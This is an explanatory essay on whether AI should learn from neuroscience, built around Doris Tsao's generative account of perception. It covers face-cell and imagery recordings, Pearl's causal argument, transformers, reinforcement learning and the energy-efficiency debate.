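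The argument shows that the two edges must influence each other somehow, but not that they do so through a top-down re-creation of the scene. Cells could also exchange signals through intermediaries in their own area, or in loops between neighbouring areas, until only a consistent pattern remained. Yan, Qian and Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent processes synchronize local competitions into coherent perception in binocular rivalry*, attribute a similar kind of agreement to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back. The generative account needs such loops, but loops can enforce agreement without generating an image.

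Tsao found the account beautiful, but said that her laboratory had spent about five years looking for evidence of it and that "the jury is still out".

### Two faces, one percept

Researchers can look for evidence by keeping the input fixed while the percept changes. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image, and people see one image at a time, switching every few seconds. Hesse and Tsao used rivalry in *A new no-report paradigm*, published a month before the debate. They inferred which image a monkey was seeing from its eye movements, so reporting could not explain the results. Many face-patch cells followed the percept although the images stayed the same, as one would expect if these cells help generate it. But the researchers could also decode the image that the monkey was not seeing.

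In October 2026 Hesse, Tsao and their colleagues released a preprint that extended this work. Starr (2026) describes the method in *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality*. Two macaques wore glasses with one red and one cyan lens. The researchers showed a face to one eye, then added a different face for the other eye, while electrodes recorded hundreds of cells at once. People in this situation see only the newer face, which the team confirmed with human volunteers.

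The recordings came from IT cortex and from prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), the cells switched between representing the seen and the unseen face about every 60 milliseconds. *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知* (侯, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the two signals were about equally strong and that the team could reconstruct both faces. It quotes Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos of the University of Athens, who says nobody had noticed the switching before because earlier researchers recorded one cell at a time and averaged over many trials, which would have blurred such quick changes.

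Tsao had described related unpublished work on Mindscape. She thought that conscious perception comes in separate frames, and that between frames, for up to a few hundred milliseconds, the cells represent something other than what we see while the brain takes measurements for the next frame. The preprint supports the claim that the cells sometimes represent something we don't see. Its support for the generative account is less clear, because if the brain's later areas generate what we see, a strong signal there for an unseen face needs explaining. Hesse and Tsao's team speculate that the brain is considering alternative interpretations without letting them disturb behaviour. They also found that cells responded more sharply to the seen face's features when representing that face than to the unseen face's features when representing the unseen one. This sharper response might mark the version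 that reaches awareness.

Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum, whom 侯 also quotes, praised the work but pointed out that it does not address why the monkey sees one face and not the other. A generative account of conscious perception ought to explain that. What the monkeys saw was also inferred from what people reported, so the link between the alternating signals and awareness is indirect.

### Seeing and imagining

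Imagination is a more direct test of whether the brain can generate a visual code by itself, because the imagined object is not in view. Caltech's *Imagine That* describes an experiment by Varun Wadia, Tsao's former doctoral student, with Tsao, Ueli Rutishauser and others; *Science* published it on 9 April 2026. The participants had epilepsy, and their doctors had temporarily placed electrodes in their brains to monitor seizures. The team used the electrodes to record single cells in ventral temporal cortex, which serves object recognition in people much as IT cortex does in monkeys.

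The participants first looked at hundreds of images. These included faces, animals, plants, words and small objects such as sunglasses, according to WGCU's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026). Wadia and colleagues report in the study's preprint, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, that about 80% of the cells that responded to images followed the axis code. The participants then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects they had seen.

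According to the abstract reprinted in *how brain retrieves previously viewed* (2026), 43 of the 107 axis-coding cells the team recorded during this part became active again. Their responses were proportional in strength to the imagined object's position along each cell's preferred axis. So a cell that fired more for one object than another when the person saw them tended to do the same when the person imagined them with their eyes closed. The team could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity, and could still tell whether a person was seeing or imagining. Wadia and colleagues call the findings "single-neuron evidence for a generative model in the human brain". In an independent commentary, *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (2026), Fleming and Dijkstra agree that such evidence is rare and that imagery reactivates a perceptual code in a substantial subset of cells.

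This is the best evidence so far that the brain has the mechanism the generative account requires. Signals from inside the brain can drive object cells along the same axes as signals from the eyes. But the account's main claim is that this happens whenever we see, and the experiment tested whether it happens when we imagine. Most of the cells did not reactivate. The region is also a late stage of vision, so the recordings don't show whether imagining a saxophone makes V2 produce a saxophone's edges. The team doesn't yet know where the signal that triggers the reactivation comes from, and plans to look for its source.

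There is also some doubt about how visual this activity is. *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery*, a review of brain-imaging research, cautions that activity in this region during imagery may partly reflect meaning or memory, especially when the task puts weak demands on imagery. Wadia told Caltech that the team's analysis showed the reactivation was visual, and the match with each cell's axis makes a purely verbal explanation less likely. Two weeks later, *Imagination is not just replaying what we see and hear* (Bradford, 2026) reported on findings that differ from earlier work on how much imagining and perceiving overlap, so the overlap may depend on the task and the brain region.

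Evidence from seeing itself is harder to get, but one recent experiment comes close. *How One Glimpse Changes Our Neurons and What We See*, from the Harvard Brain Science Initiative, describes how Marcelo Armendariz and colleagues recorded single cells while people looked at black-and-white pictures that at first seem to be meaningless blobs. After one brief look at the original photograph, people could recognise what was in the picture, and their cells responded differently to the same blobs. The results suggest that the cortex does this through its own back-and-forth processing, without help from memory structures. But feedback could change the cells' response by favouring one interpretation, without re-creating the scene. The face–vase picture could provide a more demanding test. If feedback generates both edges from a single interpretation, then blocking it while someone looks at the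 picture should sometimes produce conflicting interpretations of the left and right edges.

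## Whether AI should still learn from the brain

Tsao's title promised insights from neuroscience to an audience that wanted to know what AI should do next. For such insights to help AI, three claims have to hold:

1. The brain builds a structured model of the world.
2. AI systems lack such a model, or acquire one less well than brains do.
3. Studying the brain is a practical way to supply it.

This is a reconstruction from her title and assigned reading. It is useful because the other speakers accepted different parts of it. An engineer can agree that brains model the world better than machines do but still think more computing power will close the gap sooner than neuroscience will.

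### Structure in the brain

Speakers at the debate often described deep learning as a machine version of System 1, Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. According to gigasquid, Kahneman objected that human System 1 covers much more than the AI version does, including a model of the world. He therefore agreed with Tsao that the brain has such a model, and probably that AI lacked one in 2020. He placed the model in fast, automatic processing. Tsao also looks for it there, in processes such as seeing the half-hidden mug as whole without deliberating.

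In VentureBeat's account, Pearl also said that people use innate structures to question the world and learn from it, as newborns do. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made the related point on Brain Inspired in 2022 that the genome holds far less information than the brain's wiring. As a rough estimate, the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits. In a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37), so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would need nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

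The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. Zador thinks these rules account for most of what most animals can do, because an insect can't spend its first months learning how the world works. Tsao guessed on the same podcast that much of what the genome wires in concerns the geometry of a three-dimensional world and how things in it transform.

The arithmetic shows only that the rules are short, not what they contain. A general-purpose learning rule could be as short as a description of geometry. Tsao herself mentioned evidence that the brain is very flexible. A mouse can learn to move a cursor by controlling the activity of almost any set of neurons an experimenter picks, which she found "pretty shocking".

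The recordings of monkeys and people strongly support a structured code for what objects are. They offer much less support for the other half of a model of the world, the rules for how a scene will change. Blake Richards, the third guest on the podcast, suspects that the brain represents objects separately from the relations between them, so that it can apply a familiar relation to a new object. His laboratory trained a network with two separate streams, without labels, to predict what comes next. One stream came to represent objects' fixed features and the other their movement, though the brain may do it differently.

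### What AI lacked in 2020, and what it lacks now

Li criticised the AI of 2020 for learning from data that people had selected and labelled, whereas animals learn by acting. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that a "fundamentally critical loop between perception and actuation" drives learning, planning and reasoning. According to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), research on the evolution of nervous systems had inspired her, and she thought the next big problem was to build agents that learn by interacting with the world. So she agreed with Tsao that biology was worth studying, but emphasised behaviour more than the neural code.

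Pearl's objection was more basic: no amount of data can supply certain kinds of knowledge. Suppose a system has a thousand records of a lamp and a switch. In half of them both are on, and in the other half both are off. The records fit the hypothesis that the switch controls the lamp, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that the lamp controls the switch. In the notation Pearl uses, both hypotheses give

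*P*(lamp on | switch on) = 1

but they disagree about *P*(lamp on | do(switch on)), the probability that the lamp is on if someone sets the switch by hand. It is 1 if the switch controls the lamp, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Another million records of the same kind would not settle the question. Pearl concluded that the structure has to come from outside the data, and in a form that people can understand.

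An agent that can press the switch could settle it with one push, which connects Pearl's point to Li's. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, connected the two at a meeting of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT in October 2023. In a panel transcript from CBMM (2023), he says that correlations are enough for a system that only predicts, but a system that has to change the world must understand causes and so needs to do experiments. Tversky's talk was also about the body, though no written account gives its argument. In her book *Mind in Motion* (2019), she argues that spatial thinking, which grows out of perceiving space and acting in it, is the foundation of thought.

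Some structure can develop without a body, however. In another transcript from the meeting, CBMM (2023), Nancy Kanwisher, who studies face recognition in people, described a network that her laboratory had trained on several hundred categories of objects and several hundred of faces. The network had never moved or touched anything, yet it divided into two systems, one needed almost entirely for faces and the other for objects.

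Language models have since weakened the claim that AI lacks a model of the world. At the 2020 debate, Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who studies common sense, warned that scaling up the existing approach would not produce one: "GPT-4, -5, or -6 may not cut it." When ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Earlier, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946, according to a report in The Decoder that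 month.

The mathematical result has little bearing on mugs and books, but the ARC-AGI-3 score is more relevant. To do well, a system has to work out what its own actions will change, which is one purpose of a model of the world. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the CBMM panel that a few years earlier he would have wondered whether AI needed a body, or a simulated world, to form abstract concepts. The internet turned out to offer another way, he said, because it held more information than anyone had realised. He compared it to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution.

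The argument that AI acquires such a model less well than brains do has held up better. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), from a US National Science Foundation workshop held in August 2025, identifies three gaps: AI can't interact with the physical world, it learns in ways that leave it brittle, and it uses unsustainable amounts of energy and data. The first claim is too strong, since robots and driverless cars do operate in the physical world. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test how well a machine handles a real mug, or how much experience and electricity it needs to learn how.

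### The brain as a source of designs

Even if brains still do some of this better, engineers don't need to copy them. Most of the dispute since 2020 has been about this, and some of the strongest evidence against Tsao's side comes from her allies. Zador is a leading advocate of NeuroAI, research that uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI to explain the brain. In 2022 he told Brain Inspired that almost all the major advances in AI had come from looking at neuroscience. But in a November 2024 interview, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he called transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", because they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain.

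The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind large language models and the T in GPT. Its main departure from the brain is a step known as attention. An ordinary layer of a network multiplies incoming activity by fixed weights. Attention instead compares every pair of words in the input. In simplified form, the score for words *i* and *j* is

score(*i*, *j*) = (*Q***x**ᵢ) · (*K***x**ⱼ)

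where **x**ᵢ and **x**ⱼ are the network's current activity for the two words, and *Q* and *K* are tables of learned weights. The higher the score, the more word *j* influences what the network computes for word *i*. Both sides of the dot are activity, so one set of signals multiplies another. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls this "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons". The essay adds that transformers have no internal sense of time. ChatGPT could not, without an extra tool, obey a request to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada.

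Attention also bears on Tsao's question on Brain Inspired about how the brain links things it has never linked before. If someone asks a listener to hug her when they meet at a conference, the listener's brain immediately links the cells that represent her face to those that represent hugging. Engineers had a working answer to a similar problem before neuroscientists had found the brain's, because attention scores can link any two items as needed without changing any weights.

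Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Zador at the 2023 meeting. He credited neuroscience with the basic idea that large networks of simple units can learn complicated things, and with smaller ideas such as dropout, a training method in which units randomly fall silent, as neurons sometimes do. But he told the CBMM panel that AI may already have taken most of the inspiration it could get from the brain. For 50 years he had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he said, "I no longer really believe that." His reason was that digital networks may be a better form of intelligence, since they store more knowledge in fewer connections and engineers can run many identical copies of one network. Hassabis largely agreed, though he still saw room for ideas from neuroscience about memory.

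The success of transformers shows that engineers can make great progress without copying the brain, but they may still have something to learn from it. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between neuroscience and AI for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection is growing but narrow. Much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts, and he thinks the actual mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe "surprisingly little" to neuroscience. This fits Hinton's view of the past better than his view of the future, because AI researchers rarely read recent neuroscience and so haven't tested whether it would help.

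Koch disagreed with Tsao about this more plainly than any other speaker in 2020, when he called his talk "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI". No written account gives his reasons, but the biological findings he described at the 2023 meeting can serve as an argument for his title. According to CBMM, he said that biologists had so far counted about 5,200 types of brain cell in the mouse, with roughly 100 in any one area, and that artificial networks ignore these differences. Most connections in the cortex run sideways or backwards, and most models leave those out too. Koch himself concluded that nobody can understand the brain without knowing its cell types. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the brain is a very poor blueprint until someone finds out which of these details matter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests instead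 that this diversity and complexity could show how to make AI better.

Sutton's complaint helps to explain why it is so hard to tell which details matter. VentureBeat reports him as saying that both neuroscience and AI lack a high-level understanding of what the mind is for. Without one, a researcher can't easily separate the features of the brain that serve its purpose from accidents of biology. Sutton's candidate was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward. One standard equation for it gives the value *V* of being in state *s*:

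*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*r* + *γV*(*s*′)]

For each action *a*, the agent considers every state *s*′ that might follow. It multiplies the value of that state by *γ*, a number below 1 that discounts the value because it comes later, and adds the immediate reward *r*. It then weights each total by its probability *P*, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest sum. The term *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is a model of the world, a rule for how things change when the agent acts. Sutton agreed with Tsao that an intelligent system needs such a model, but his reason came from the agent's goal. The agent can learn the model from experience, without help from a neuroscientist. Zador would reply that reinforcement learning is itself one of the ideas AI took from neuroscience.

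Marblestone took Tsao's side on whether brain research is worth the investment, though no written account gives his case for neurotechnology. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argues that faster progress in AI requires investment in basic NeuroAI research. Its 27 authors include Marblestone and Tsao, as well as Bengio and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning. The paper proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the real one does. This is a sensible place for NeuroAI to compete, because there is no internet-sized record of animal experience to train on. The test also gives neurotechnology an obvious use, because researchers can measure and change Koch's details to find out which ones matter.

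### Data and energy

Advocates of NeuroAI now rely heavily on the argument that brains are efficient. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* puts data and energy first in its list of lessons, and Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy to learn and adapt over a lifetime.

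A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, more than 300 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because one training run serves millions of users while every person has to learn separately, and because the figure for the brain leaves out the energy that went into evolving its starting design.

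Part of the brain's advantage may also lie in its hardware. Hinton said that the property that lets engineers copy digital networks exactly also makes those networks use a lot of energy. He named "fast weights", connection strengths that change quickly, as an idea from the brain that AI had yet to use. Present chips handle fast weights badly because they gain efficiency by applying the same weights to many examples at once. *NeuroAI and Beyond* recommends sparse, event-driven computation, in which units work only when a signal arrives. These lessons apply to chip designers as much as to people who write learning algorithms. They would let a model of the world take less energy to run, but would not improve the model itself.

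Hinton doubts that the brain has much of an advantage in learning from little data. He told the CBMM panel that researchers used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that had no prior knowledge. A large language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, so the gap between the number of examples it needs for a new task and the number the undergraduate needs is much smaller. Like Zador in his argument about the genome, Hinton thinks that a learner needs few examples when it starts with rich prior knowledge. They differ over where a machine should get that knowledge. Hinton's models get it from huge quantities of human text, while Zador and Tsao hope to find the compact version that evolution produced. Hinton's approach already works for tasks that people have written about at length, but the compact version would be more useful for handling objects, because much of what people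 know about that has never been put into words.

Hassabis suggested another use for neuroscience that doesn't depend on the brain having a better design. He told the same panel that AI badly needs analysis techniques, and that neuroscientists could use their skills to find out what happens inside large models. Tsao had made a similar suggestion in 2017 about the units of deep networks.

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an October interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who signed the 2022 paper and has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It sums up the outlook by saying that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still reveal secrets for AI in the long term. This is plausible, but the forecast has no date, so it is hard to prove wrong and gives an AI company little reason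 to change its plans now.

### Tsao's later position

Tsao has continued to argue that AI should learn from the brain. In January 2022 she told Brain Inspired that NeuroAI was as fundamental as physics or chemistry. She said it seemed "ridiculous" to ignore the structure the brain had developed over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, when identifying it could give AI a huge leap. She wanted to understand, for example, how the brain learns to recognise a face from only a few observations. She didn't think AI researchers had all lost interest in the brain, and her example was Hinton, who had always seen understanding it as his main goal, though he announced his change of mind in October 2023.

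Her next project gives her the means to test her view. In December 2025 Astera Institute, a research organisation in California, announced in *Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program* that she would be chief scientist of Astera Neuro, with more than $600 million over ten years. Astera also has a programme to develop artificial general intelligence, and expects the two teams to work together. It says the brain's principles could make AI far more efficient, because the brain runs on 20 watts and can learn from sparse data.

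The programme's central idea is that the brain's code is compositional, meaning that it combines a limited set of elements according to rules, as a language combines words. For example, if the brain represents what an object is separately from where it is, ten codes for objects and ten for places can represent a hundred situations. The team plans to record activity on a large scale, work out the elements and rules, and then write new combinations into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted experience. This would be a much stricter test than predicting how cells respond to pictures. Astera acknowledges that the compositional account is still a hypothesis.

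On 2 December, The Transmitter's *Contrary to news report, Doris Tsao ‘not moving to China’* (2026) reported that Tsao was planning to leave Berkeley for Astera. The *South China Morning Post* had reported a few days earlier that she would set up a laboratory at a new university in Hangzhou, but she said she would stay in California. At Astera she plans to study and engineer consciousness. Astera Institute's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* describes consciousness as the process by which the brain builds symbols (stable representations of the world and the self) and combines them into a model of reality.

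This is a much larger ambition than offering insights to engineers, and achieving it would not necessarily lead to better AI, since a theory could explain experience without making a machine more capable. But Astera also intends to use the team's findings to build AI world models and run them in varied real situations, mainly to test the neuroscience. Those tests could also show whether a model built on the brain's principles does better than one that learned without them.
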